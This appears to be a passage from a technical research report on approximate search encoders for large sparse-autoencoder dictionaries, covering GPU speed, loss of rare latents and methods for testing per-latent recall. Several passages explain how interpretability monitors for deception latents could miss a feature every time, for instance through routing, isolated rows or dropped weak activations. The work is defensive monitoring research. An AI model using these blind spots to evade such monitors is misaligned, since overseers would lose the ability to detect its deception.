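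Bistras and Johnson did not profile the program, so they can only suggest possible causes. One is sorting tokens by expert and sending each to the right bank. Others are the many small matrix products, the fixed amount of space the program sets aside for each bank, and the optimizer, which updates all 65,536 latents at every step whether or not a token used them. They think a fused program that combines these steps might be faster.

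The hierarchical coder, in contrast, trained slightly faster than its operation count would suggest. Its children happened to need exactly as many operations as it saved by omitting the extra loss that revives dead latents in the ordinary TopK coder. It was still faster than the TopK coder because a simple implementation of that loss moves a lot of data through memory.

The savings claimed for Switch coders are also counts of operations. Mudide observed that wider TopK coders took much longer to train, which suggests that a smaller encoder would help, but gave no training time for a Switch coder. One reader of the released code noticed that it appeared to score every expert's latents and then discard those from the closed experts. If so, the code does all the encoder arithmetic that the design is meant to avoid.

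Training times are a poor guide to encoding times. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports both times for a base coder and a larger one in four settings. The larger coder took 5 to 11 times as long to train, but its forward pass took only 3% to 62% longer, a difference that was small compared with the measurement uncertainty. At those sizes, fixed overheads probably took up most of the forward pass's time, so an encoder that scored fewer latents would have saved little. NR-SAE's slow training does not prove that a finished NR-SAE encoder would be slow, since encoding needs no optimizer.

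#### Large dictionaries on GPUs

A router could save more time with a very large dictionary, but memory limits how much it actually saves. The table estimates the time to encode a batch of 8,192 tokens on eight H200s, using a Switch coder with 2^24 latents at Kimi K2's width. Exact encoding takes 308 milliseconds. The estimates assume an even load and exclude the time spent sorting tokens by expert.

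| Experts | Reduction in operations | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 times | 19 ms | 16 |
| 64 | 64 times | 6.3 ms | 49 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 times | 6.3 ms | 49 |

With 64 or more experts, reading the weights limits the speed, as it does for clustering. Going from 64 experts to 4,096 saves no time at this batch size and probably makes duplication much worse. The 4,096 smaller experts are faster only in batches of more than about 10,700 tokens, where arithmetic starts to limit the coder with 64 experts.

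The hierarchical design is better suited to GPUs because every token uses the same parents. A dictionary of about 2^24 latents could have 262,144 parents with 63 children each. In large batches, scoring the parents would take about 4.7 microseconds of GPU time per token. Fetching the matrices of 32 active parents would add at most 0.8 microseconds, or 16%, though they account for only 0.1% of the multiplications. Encoding would be about 55 times faster than exact encoding, which takes about 300 microseconds. The encoder weights would also shrink from 240 GB to about 34 GB, since the children of each parent share one small matrix. But if the pattern on Gemma 2 2B continued, such a dictionary would reconstruct activations only about as well as an ordinary one with a million latents.

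Where the experts are stored also affects the speed. Mudide and colleagues expect the largest gains from putting each expert on its own GPU in a big training run. That arrangement works well if all the GPUs receive similar amounts of work, but a monitor that encodes one token at a time would leave seven of eight GPUs idle while the eighth read its expert's weights. With 64 experts, that read takes 0.8 milliseconds, eight times faster than exact encoding. Splitting every expert across all eight GPUs reduces the time to 0.1 milliseconds.

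Specialised experts make it harder to balance the load. When Xu and colleagues encoded 1,500 past-tense verbs, a small group of experts handled most of the activations in the multi-expert coders, while the coder with one open expert spread them evenly. Specialised experts should concentrate activations in this way, but a batch of similar texts can then overload a few GPUs. If one GPU receives twice its share of the work and arithmetic limits the speed, the whole batch takes twice as long. A router that balanced its load on mixed web text could still overload some GPUs on an archive consisting mainly of code.

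An engineer can measure most of these effects before training anything. An encoder with random weights takes as long to run as a trained one of the same shape, so a few hours of timing can show whether a design is faster than dense matrix multiplication on the available GPUs. Uneven load can't be predicted from random weights, but the engineer can simulate it by sending a realistic excess of tokens to some experts.

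## How approximate encoding can lose rare features

Average recall is calculated over all activations, and rare latents contribute very few of them. In a collection of 3 billion tokens with 64 active latents each, exact encoding produces 192 billion activations. A latent that is active on one token in ten million accounts for about 300 of these. An encoder that misses all 300 lowers average recall by less than two billionths, which is too small to notice. Even the loss of a large part of the dictionary can go unnoticed in the average.

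### How little the rarer half contributes

Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density is roughly normally distributed. A latent's density can then be written as

p = m × 10^(σZ)

where m is the median density, Z is a standard normal variable and σ is the standard deviation in powers of ten. Under TopK every token has k active latents, so average recall equals the share of all activations that the search finds, and each latent counts in proportion to p. Weighting a normal distribution by 10^(σZ) gives another normal distribution with the same width, moved up by σ × ln 10 standard deviations. The latents below the median therefore supply this share of all activations:

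share of the rarer half = Φ(−σ × ln 10)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, σ is 1 and the share is Φ(−2.30), or 1.1%. In a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, an encoder could miss every activation of 8.4 million of them and still have a recall of 98.9%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. Gao and colleagues plot densities counted over 15 million tokens but give no standard deviation. We can check the spread indirectly by counting silent latents, because a wider spread leaves more latents too rare to activate in a finite sample. In their dictionary of 16 million latents, 7% did not activate in ten million tokens. With k = 64, a spread of a factor of ten would have left 28% silent, so the true spread would be nearer a factor of five. With k = 256, it would be about a factor of eight. Their training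 also revived latents that were silent for ten million tokens, which narrows the lower end of the distribution.

Two other sources give different answers. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B with k = 50, treats having about 10% of latents silent over 100,000 tokens as satisfactory. For its dictionaries of 32,768 latents, that implies a spread of about a factor of nine. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a different curve to the latent densities of dictionaries that Gao and colleagues released. The curve makes the density of the ith most common latent proportional to 1/(i + 6.8), which gives the rarer half a larger share.

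| Basis of the estimate | Spread | Share of activations from the rarer half |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed spread | Factor of 10 | 1.1% |
| *Llama Scope*, 32,768 latents | Factor of 9 | 1.4% |
| Gao and colleagues, 16 million latents, if k = 256 | Factor of 8 | 2% |
| Gao and colleagues, 16 million latents, if k = 64 | Factor of 5 | 5% |
| Ayonrinde's curve, 16 million latents | – | 5% |
| Ayonrinde's curve, 32,768 latents | – | 8% |

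The last two figures are probably too high, because Ayonrinde found that the rarest latents were less common than the curve predicts. The 1% figure is therefore at the low end of a plausible range of about 1% to 8%. Even so, an encoder could reach 95% recall, a level at which retrieval benchmarks often compare indexes, while losing most or all of the rarer half of the dictionary. Robustness-δ@K, Wang and colleagues' proposed measure, would not detect the loss either, because it scores each query as a whole.

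### Random misses and repeated misses

Two encoders with 99% overall recall can carry very different risks of missing a rare latent. Suppose the first misses each activation with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. If a transcript activates a deception latent on five tokens, the chance of missing all five activations is one in ten billion. The second encoder always finds almost every latent but never returns the deception latent, so it misses all five. Measuring recall per latent, as the share of a latent's activations under exact encoding that the approximate encoder also finds, distinguishes the two encoders.

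An encoder can miss a latent for several reasons, and only some of them have to do with rarity.

| Cause | Worse for rare latents? | Pattern of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no graph links lead to the latent | Not directly | Every time, if there are none |
| Row lies far from its cluster's centre | Not directly | On most tokens |
| Encoder row is short | Only if rare latents have shorter rows | Often every time, in some graphs |
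| Index fitted to sample text | Yes | Every time, in some designs |
| Router trained on average loss | Yes | Every time, in some kinds of text |
| Score close to the cutoff | No | Mostly random |

### Latents that no path reaches

A graph search can return a latent only if it starts at that latent or follows a link to it. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls a stored vector unreachable if it has outgoing links but no incoming ones in any layer of the graph. A search that starts elsewhere will miss that vector, whatever the query.

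In one study, building an HNSW graph very rarely created unreachable vectors, but updating one did. Deleting a vector can make its neighbour unreachable if it held the only link to that neighbour. Each round of the test deleted 5% of the vectors in a standard set of image descriptors and then reinserted them. After about 3,000 rounds, between 3% and 4% of the vectors were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Lengthening the candidate list did not help, because a search cannot find a vector that has no path to it.

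A finished dictionary needs no such updates, so this result is mostly reassuring. But it is a reason to remove dead latents before building the graph, because deleting them afterwards could make live ones unreachable.

In graphs that choose links by largest inner product, most links lead to the longest vectors. In the largest graph that Liu and colleagues examined, with 5 million vectors, the longest 5% received 99% of all links. If every vector has 32 outgoing links, the other 4.75 million vectors have on average about a third of an incoming link each, so at least about two thirds of them have none. In a sparse coder, each of these unlinked vectors could be a live latent that belongs in some token's encoding.

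A latent can also be unreachable from where the search starts, even if it has incoming links. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High Dimensional Data* (2016) measured the share of vectors that had no path to any of a query's true neighbours. This was 60% on one dataset and 0.04% on another for KGraph, which links vectors only to their closest neighbours, and zero on both for HNSW.

A path may also exist but be so long that finding it takes too much computation. *The Geometry of Hierarchical Navigation* (2026) cites experiments on specially constructed data, some of it in only two dimensions, where HNSW had to examine a fixed fraction of the collection to reach high accuracy. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) describes a way to resume an HNSW search where it stopped and look for the neighbours it missed.

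None of these failures depends on density as such. They depend on where the latent's row lies and how long it is.

### Isolated rows and short rows

In the idealized case, a clustering index finds 98% of the activations of latents whose rows have a cosine of 0.6 with their cluster's centre, but only 5% for latents with a cosine of 0.1. Suppose most of a dictionary's latents are at 0.6, and the isolated latents at 0.1 supply 1% of all activations. Average recall is then 97% instead of 98%, although the index misses 95% of the isolated latents' activations.

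Rows are far from a centre when few other rows resemble them. Templeton and colleagues found that latents for related concepts tend to have similar decoder vectors. Near an immunology latent, for example, they found groups of latents for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines. If encoder rows follow the same pattern, a latent with many similar latents will have a row close to its cluster's centre, while a latent unlike any other in the dictionary may have a row far from every centre. Dictionaries split common topics into many latents, so a latent for a rare topic may well have fewer similar ones. Isolated latents would then tend to be those for rare topics, but no one has measured whether they are.

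Whether these misses are random depends on which other latents are active, because they can move a cluster centre's score above or below the threshold for searching that cluster. The encoder will sometimes find a latent that appears in many contexts. But a narrow latent that always appears in the same kind of sentence is active alongside much the same latents each time, so the encoder will tend to find it always or never.

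Short encoder rows cause trouble mainly in inner-product graphs. Liu and colleagues calculated that when one random vector is 1.16 times as long as another, it has the larger inner product with a query in 56% of the cases where both products are positive. This advantage is small in a single comparison, but a short vector has to beat every longer vector in the collection, so its disadvantage grows with the collection's size. When Liu and colleagues took smaller random samples of an image dataset, which kept the distribution of lengths the same, the bias towards long vectors weakened. A dictionary of 16 million latents is therefore more exposed to this bias than one of 65,000.

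This harms rare latents more than common ones only if their rows are shorter. Gao and colleagues' recipe starts all the rows at the same length, and the reconstruction loss changes a row only on tokens that activate its latent, so a rare latent's row gets fewer updates. It ends up shorter than the rows of common latents if training lengthens those rows, and longer if training shrinks them. A plot of row length against density shows which has happened.

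### Indexes and routers that learn from common text

Rarity matters directly when the index learns from sample activations. MLANN is the clearest example because it can return a latent only if that latent was active somewhere in its sample. We can estimate how many latents this excludes from the density distribution. The estimates below are for a dictionary of 16.8 million latents with k = 64 and a spread of a factor of five.

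| Sample size | Latents absent from the sample | H200 time for exact encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 39% | 5 minutes |
| 10 million tokens | 7% | 50 minutes |
| 100 million tokens | 0.3% | 8 hours |

With the smallest sample, the index could never return about 6.5 million of the latents. These latents account for only 5% of all activations, so average recall could still be 95%. Even the largest sample leaves out about 50,000 latents.

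More text is easy to get, but random text is an inefficient way to find rare latents. The engineer could instead collect passages on the subjects of interest or have a language model write them. Generated text helps least with the rarest latents, which need it most. Using a dictionary of 2 million latents, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of eight generated texts activated the rarest quarter of the test latents 18% of the time and the most common quarter 79% of the time.

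RoarGraph and networks that choose clusters fail less abruptly, since both can still reach a latent that was absent from the sample.

A router trained jointly with the dictionary has a similar bias because of its objective. Gao and colleagues define a latent's importance as its average squared activation over all tokens, which approximates its effect on reconstruction error. If two latents are equally strong when active, one that is active on one token in a thousand is 10,000 times as important as one that is active on one token in ten million. The router therefore learns to divide text by its common features. Load balancing does not correct this, because it only evens out the number of tokens per expert.

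In normal use, routing may still work well for a rare latent, because the latent forms in whichever expert receives its tokens during training. But the encoder can miss the feature in text that the router sends to a different expert. For example, if the training text contained deception mainly in conversations, a deception latent may exist only in an expert that handles conversations. When the same deception appears in a code comment, the router sends it to a different expert and the encoder misses it every time.

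Common features avoid this problem by having a copy in each expert, but rare ones may not occur often enough to get those copies. Suppose a feature's tokens are spread evenly over 16 experts, with only one expert active per token. Each expert receives only a sixteenth of the occurrences, so the feature has to be about 16 times as common to get a latent in every expert as it would to get one in an undivided dictionary.

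### Weak activations near the cutoff

A well-tuned encoder probably misses mostly weak activations, because many latents have nearly equal scores near the cutoff. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found about 21 active latents per activation on average. The strongest accounted for about 49% of the total strength and the second for about 10%, leaving roughly 2% for each of the other 19 or so. Small errors in the scores can easily change which of these weaker latents the encoder selects.

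These misses depend on how strongly a latent activates, so they affect common and rare latents alike. They are mostly random, because a latent close to the cutoff on one token may be far above it on the next.

Many missed weak activations do no harm. Templeton and colleagues found that latents become less specific as their activations weaken. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, seemed to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They also observed that setting small activations to zero can make latents more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. The exception is a feature that the model only ever represents weakly, such as an early hint of a plan that it never states. An encoder that tends to drop weak activations would repeatedly miss such a feature, and a monitor with a low alarm threshold would depend on those activations.

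### The case that rare latents are safe

K-means, HNSW and hashing build their indexes from the encoder rows, which don't record how often each latent is active (its density), so they cannot use density to favour common latents. If a row's position and length are also unrelated to its density, rare latents have the same recall on average as common ones. A recall of 99% then means that the search finds about 99% of rare activations too, and the encoder is very unlikely to lose the whole rarer half of the latents.

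Rare latents may even be easier to find. Even a latent that is rarely active must outscore nearly all of the millions of others when it is. Rare latents are often specific, and a specific latent can activate very strongly on the text it describes. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. Almost any index would find a latent that scores so far above the others.

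This argument is sound for the average rare latent, provided the index really was built from the dictionary alone. It has two weaknesses.

The index doesn't use density, but the positions and lengths of the rows could still be related to it, because training determines both. Rare latents are trained on fewer examples. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, in which a feature that occurs once in 15 million tokens appears about 2,700 times, while one that occurs once in a thousand appears 40 million times. The rarer latent's row is likely to be less accurate, which would lower its scores and make it harder to find. Ayonrinde suggests that underused latents get fewer updates, become less useful and are then used even less, until some of them die.

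The argument's second weakness is that it applies only to unfitted indexes, which are the least likely to work well on activations. In the tests on attention vectors, the best-performing methods had all learned from sample queries. An engineer who adopts a fitted index for speed loses the guarantee that the index ignores density.

An equal average can also hide losses that matter to someone who relies on particular latents. Suppose an index can never return 1% of latents, chosen without regard to density. A monitor that watches 50 latents then has a 39% chance of including at least one that the index can never return.

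### What exact encoding already misses

Even a perfect search can find only latents that the dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues measured coverage of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods). They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about each concept, took the five strongest latents on the last token, and had a person judge whether a generated description of any of these latents specifically named the concept. They then compared the results with how often the word for each concept appeared in text similar to the training data.

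The threshold frequency, at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent, depended on the number of live latents, so dead latents add nothing to coverage. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by that number, all three dictionaries followed roughly the same S-shaped curve. Coverage therefore falls gradually as concepts become rarer, and some concepts well above the threshold have no latent while some below it do. The curve is based on single words for familiar things. An abstract property such as deception has no single word to count, so its threshold could be quite different.

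When a latent is missing, a combination of other latents can sometimes carry the same information. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A monitor could use such a combination, but only if someone knew to look for it.

Too few examples can also keep a concept out of a small dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used a collection of bird photographs to look for a latent for purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved with the best-matching latent showed a bird with purple underparts, which the study attributes to how few such photographs there were. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised sparse autoencoders for rare concepts in a particular field, because ordinary ones represent these concepts poorly.

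Good reconstruction does not show that a coder has learned the rare features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained coders on 5 million to 500 million activations. In one series on Gemma-2-2B, the coder trained on 5 million activations reconstructed almost as well as the 500-million reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million, 29% did. Some of the mismatch would occur anyway, because two coders trained on the same data also learn different latents. Average reconstruction quality hides the loss of individual latents, much as average recall does in a search.

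Other losses affect concepts that do have a latent:

- **Absorption.** A general latent can stay inactive on cases that a more specific one covers, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not consistently reduce this.
- **Changes in wording.** *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared prompts with more specific versions of them. In deeper layers, about half of the latents active on the original were inactive on the more specific version.
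- **Deliberate removal.** Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 65,536 latents from Goodfire and found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which are the ones a safety team would want most.

A search that misses 1% of activations looks minor compared with these losses. About 40% of London's boroughs had no latent in a dictionary of 34 million, and no search index would change that. For a researcher exploring what a model represents, a wider dictionary with approximate search could well reveal more rare features than a narrower one with exact search, even if the approximate search misses some.

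The comparison is less favourable for a monitor. Its builder chooses latents from the dictionary and uses exact encoding to check that they respond to the right text. Gaps in the dictionary limit which monitors can be built, and the check reveals absorption if the test examples are varied enough. But a latent that the approximate search never returns passes the same check. In use, it is always recorded as inactive, just as it would be if the feature were absent.

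## Testing an approximate encoder

An approximate search can always miss a certain latent without anyone noticing in ordinary use. To detect this, an engineer has to run the exact and approximate encoders on the same activations and compare the results for each latent. Random text is enough to test common latents, but testing rare ones requires stored examples or specially constructed activations.

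### Comparing the encoders on random text

The engineer first encodes a random sample of tokens with both the exact and the approximate encoder. For each token, they record the latents that only the exact encoder returns, which are misses, and those that only the approximate encoder returns, which are false activations. The sample should resemble the text that the encoder will process in use. It should not overlap with any sample used to fit the index, because recall on that data may be unusually high.

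The test itself also needs checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines benchmarks by running them on coders of known quality, including two with random weights, one with shuffled decoder vectors and a perfect one that returns the true activations. An engineer can check a search test in the same way. If the engineer deletes 1,000 latents from the index, the measured recall should be zero for each of them that appears in the sample. Comparing the exact encoder with itself should give a recall of 1, or very slightly less if the two runs round near-tied scores differently.

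### How much text a rare latent needs

Measuring per-latent recall takes a lot of text for rare latents. A latent with density p is active about p × N times in N tokens, so one with density 10⁻⁷ is active about 30 times in 300 million tokens.

Suppose the search finds the latent every time in m activations. If its true miss rate is r and the misses are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is

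(1 − r)^m

This falls below 5% when r exceeds about 3/m. Thirty activations without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 activations. The times below are for exact encoding on one H200, with 16.8 million latents at Kimi K2's width.

| Density | To bound the miss rate at 10% | To bound it at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 million tokens, 15 minutes | 30 million tokens, 2.5 hours |
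| 10⁻⁶ | 30 million tokens, 2.5 hours | 300 million tokens, 25 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 300 million tokens, 25 hours | 3 billion tokens, 250 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion tokens, 250 hours | 30 billion tokens, 2,500 hours |

Running the language model to produce the activations takes about twice as long again. The bound also assumes independent trials, but activations on neighbouring tokens are not independent. If all 30 activations come from two documents, they provide little more evidence than two independent trials, so counting each document as one trial is safer.

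Grouping latents by density makes better use of a small sample. In ten million tokens, a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ activates only about once, but 100,000 such latents produce about 100,000 activations in total, which is enough to measure the group's average recall precisely.

Latents that appear more than once can show whether an average miss rate of 1% is spread over all latents or comes from a few that the search always misses. The sample contains about 50,000 pairs of activations of the same latent. The search should miss both activations in about 5 of these pairs if misses are independent, and in about 500 if it always misses the same 1% of latents.

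The engineer should also break down recall by activation strength, measured relative to the lowest score that TopK keeps or to the latent's own cutoff. If rare and common latents have similar recall at the same strength, the search is not biased against rare latents. If rare latents have lower recall even when strongly active, something in the index is probably causing it.

### Replaying stored examples

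For latents too rare to sample, the engineer can collect activating examples in advance and run the approximate encoder on them. Training is a good time to collect them because it computes every latent's score anyway. While Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would have been active about 4,000 times. Latents change during training, so the engineer should use examples from near the end and check that they still activate the latent in the finished encoder.

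Storing the activations is safer than storing short pieces of text. At Kimi K2's width, 30 activations for each of 16.8 million latents take up 7.2 TB. Text takes less space, but a latent may depend on context that a short excerpt leaves out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) shortened examples to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and many latents no longer activated on them. In a dictionary of a million latents, it excluded 79%, either for this reason or because the latent had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens.

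The stored examples should be a random selection. Interpretability tools often keep the strongest activations, which are the easiest for a search to find, so testing on those would overstate recall.

A language model can write more examples. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples for each latent and asked for ten new texts like them. Under exact encoding, 82 of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores activated on at most half of their new texts. The texts themselves were rarely the cause. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave 83% of real examples the same rating. A search test should therefore count only the generated texts on which exact encoding activates the latent, so that the dictionary's failures are not counted as search errors.

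### Building activations that contain the latent

The engineer can also construct an activation by adding the latent's decoder vector d_j to a real activation x at a chosen strength t:

x′ = x + t × d_j

This raises the latent's score by t × (w_j · d_j), where w_j is its encoder row. The engineer confirms that exact encoding activates the latent on x′, then checks whether the approximate encoder does too. Using 300 different activations as x gives 300 trials, and encoding them exactly takes about a tenth of a second. Thirty trials for every latent in the dictionary would take about 42 hours on one H200. Varying t shows how weakly the latent can activate before the search misses it.

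The choice of x matters because real activations are not random mixtures of latents. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, the researchers moved a real activation towards different targets in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the model's final layer changed most sharply. On average, this was step 41 for another real activation, step 52 for a random point, step 50 for a mixture of latents with realistic densities, and step 43 for a mixture that also had realistic similarities between its latents.

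Testing a search on unrealistic mixtures can make consistent misses look random. Because the same few latents accompany a narrow latent in real text, a clustering index may miss it there every time, but only sometimes in random mixtures. It is therefore better to take x from text on a related subject. If the latent has a stored example, starting from that example and varying only the latent's strength is better still.

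*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) constructs every activation from known features, so this kind of data can test the dictionary, encoder and index together. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and related features tend to appear together. The rarest features have a base rate of one in 2,000 activations, so testing very rare features would need different settings, which the software allows.

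### What a miss costs

Reconstruction error, the usual measure of a coder's quality, barely registers the loss of a weak latent. Suppose exact encoding leaves an error e = x − x̂, and the search then misses latent j, which has strength z_j and a decoder vector d_j of length 1. The squared error becomes

|e + z_j d_j|² = |e|² + 2 z_j (e · d_j) + z_j²

If the decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular and z_j is about the right strength, e · d_j is close to zero. The miss then adds about z_j² to the squared error.

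Squared error gives weak latents very little weight. In GPT-2 small, one of about 21 active latents supplies about half of the total strength. If the decoder vectors were perpendicular, losing that latent would remove 93% of the reconstruction's squared length, while losing the 19 weakest would remove only 3%. Averaging over tokens makes the loss of a rare latent even harder to detect. Always missing a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ adds only about a ten-millionth of its typical z_j² to the average error.

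Under TopK, a miss also creates a false activation, because the encoder fills the empty place with the next-highest-scoring latent. In the example with six latents, exact encoding returns latents 3 and 4 and reconstructs the activation perfectly. If the search misses latent 4, which has a score of 2, the encoder returns latent 2 instead, with a score of 1.6. Latent 2 overlaps with latent 4, so the squared error is 1.44, compared with 4 if there were no substitute. The substitute lowers the reconstruction error, but anyone reading the list of active latents sees the wrong one.

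False activations can make up a large share of a rare latent's recorded activations. With k = 64 and a recall of 99%, the encoder returns an average of 0.64 false activations per token. Spread evenly over 16.8 million latents, they would make each one falsely active on about one token in 26 million. For a latent with a true density of 10⁻⁷, more than a quarter of the recorded activations would then be false. The real spread is unlikely to be even, so the engineer should measure false activations for each latent that matters. An encoder with fixed cutoffs doesn't have this problem if it rescores its candidates exactly, because each latent has to exceed its own cutoff regardless of which other latents the search missed.

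### Independent and repeated misses

Even a miss rate of 10% does little harm if the misses are independent. If a deception latent activates five times in a transcript, the search misses all five activations with probability 0.1⁵, so only one such transcript in 100,000 goes undetected. But if the search misses the latent for a fixed reason, none of these transcripts is detected.

Many cases fall between these extremes, because a search may miss a latent only in certain kinds of text. The engineer can detect this by counting the transcripts in which the search misses every activation of a latent. With 10,000 transcripts, five activations in each and a 10% miss rate, independent misses would produce about 0.1 such transcripts. Finding 20 would show that the misses cluster in particular texts or latents.

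In a test, the search will miss some latents every time they activate, just by chance. If it independently missed 10% of activations and each of 16.8 million latents activated five times, it would miss about 170 latents all five times. The engineer should retest any latents that the search always missed on new activations before concluding that it can't find them.

Rebuilding the index from a different random starting point can help explain the misses that remain. If only one of the two indexes misses a latent, the cause is probably how that index's clusters or links happened to form, and searching both indexes would find the latent. If both miss it, its encoder row is probably hard to find with that type of index.

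### Is exact encoding the right reference?

Recall is calculated as if the exact encoder's output were correct, but that output is itself an approximation. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using an encoder instead of solving an optimisation problem for each token. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal description of every activation.

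In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove that a one-step encoder cannot achieve this when there are more features than dimensions. The earlier example of three features in a plane shows why. A feature that is active alone gets the right score, but when two features are active with strength 1, each lowers the other's score to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Doubling all the scores would correct this case but give the wrong strength for a feature that is active alone. A method that first identifies the two active features can then solve for both strengths exactly.

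The general proof uses the same reasoning. Before the selection step, the scores when two features are active together are the sum of the scores when each is active alone. Two features can therefore have the right scores both alone and together only if neither affects the other's score. If this holds for every pair among the N features, the matrix that maps true strengths to scores must have rank N. But the scores are computed from an activation with only M dimensions, so the rank is at most M, which is less than N.

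The theorem shows that a one-step encoder must give the wrong strengths for some combinations of features, but the encoder may still do well on most real activations. In the example with two active features, the encoder selects the right ones.

#### Experiments on better encoders

O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features at a time. They measured accuracy by the correlation between the true and recovered feature strengths.

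- When the encoders could train on the true strengths, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-step encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.
- When the encoders had the true dictionary but not the strengths, solving an optimisation problem for each input, starting from the one-step encoder's answer, worked best.
- When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, the same kind of optimisation on a sparse autoencoder's dictionary gave little benefit. Classical sparse coding, which learns its dictionary while solving these problems, scored more than 10% higher.

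They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small. A language model wrote explanations of 500 latents from each dictionary and used the explanations to predict when those latents would be active. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the one-step encoder and sparse coding, although they had not tuned their sparse coding method well. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU coders.

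Later work suggests that the dictionary is often a bigger problem than the encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionaries of trained coders but replaced their encoders with an optimisation method. On artificial data, this did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features, but the same method recovered them almost perfectly when given the true dictionary.

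More powerful encoders can also improve reconstruction without finding better features. In tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, encoders that chose latents one at a time had the lowest reconstruction error but were poor at detecting the true features. They reconstructed activations even better when the feature directions overlapped more, which suggests they were fitting the interference between features.

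Exact encoding is still the right reference for testing a search, because people use it to label latents and set alarm levels. But agreement with it does not show how well a monitor detects the feature itself. Even the best coders on this artificial data reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.97. An engineer should therefore also test the monitor on labelled text and read a sample of the passages on which the two encoders disagree, since some of the search's misses may be errors by the exact encoder.

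### Encoders that search once for each latent

Matching pursuit, a common alternative to one-step encoding, selects latents one at a time:

1. Start with the activation as the residual, the part not yet explained.
2. Find the latent whose decoder vector has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until k latents are selected.

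Each step is a separate maximum inner product search. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder that uses this procedure as its encoder and shows that the reconstruction improves with every step. With exact search and k = 64, encoding takes about 64 times as much computation as one-step encoding. For 3 billion tokens and 16.8 million latents, that is about 16,000 H200-hours instead of 250. Storing the inner products between all pairs of latents would avoid recomputing the scores, but would take about 560 TB at 16 bits per inner product.

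Fast search is therefore much more valuable for these encoders. With the clustering index described earlier, all 64 searches together would compute about 9.4 million scores, fewer than one exact pass over the dictionary. Matching pursuit can also recover from some misses. A latent that the search misses at one step remains in the residual, so a later step may find it, unless the search can never reach that latent.

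The searches may also get easier as the residual shrinks. In the idealized case with 64 active latents, the cosine between an active latent and the residual starts at 0.125 and would reach 1 when only one latent is left. Real dictionaries leave part of the activation unexplained, which limits the improvement. If 35% of the variance remains at the end, the cosine rises only from about 0.10 to 0.17.

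Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) use matching pursuit with a dictionary of real activations in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. Their method encodes each new activation with the dictionary built so far and adds it to the dictionary if the reconstruction error is too high. Building a dictionary requires about a million tokens. For GPT-2 small, this took 8 minutes on average, compared with 2 to 8 hours for a sparse autoencoder. ITDA generally reconstructed activations from Pythia models better than ReLU coders but worse than TopK coders, and it did much worse than sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B.

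Training ITDA takes little compute, which allowed Leask and colleagues to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The dictionary they examined for the 70-billion-parameter model had only 17,939 entries. At that size, 64 exact searches compute about as many scores as one pass over a million latents, so ITDA would need an index only for much larger dictionaries.

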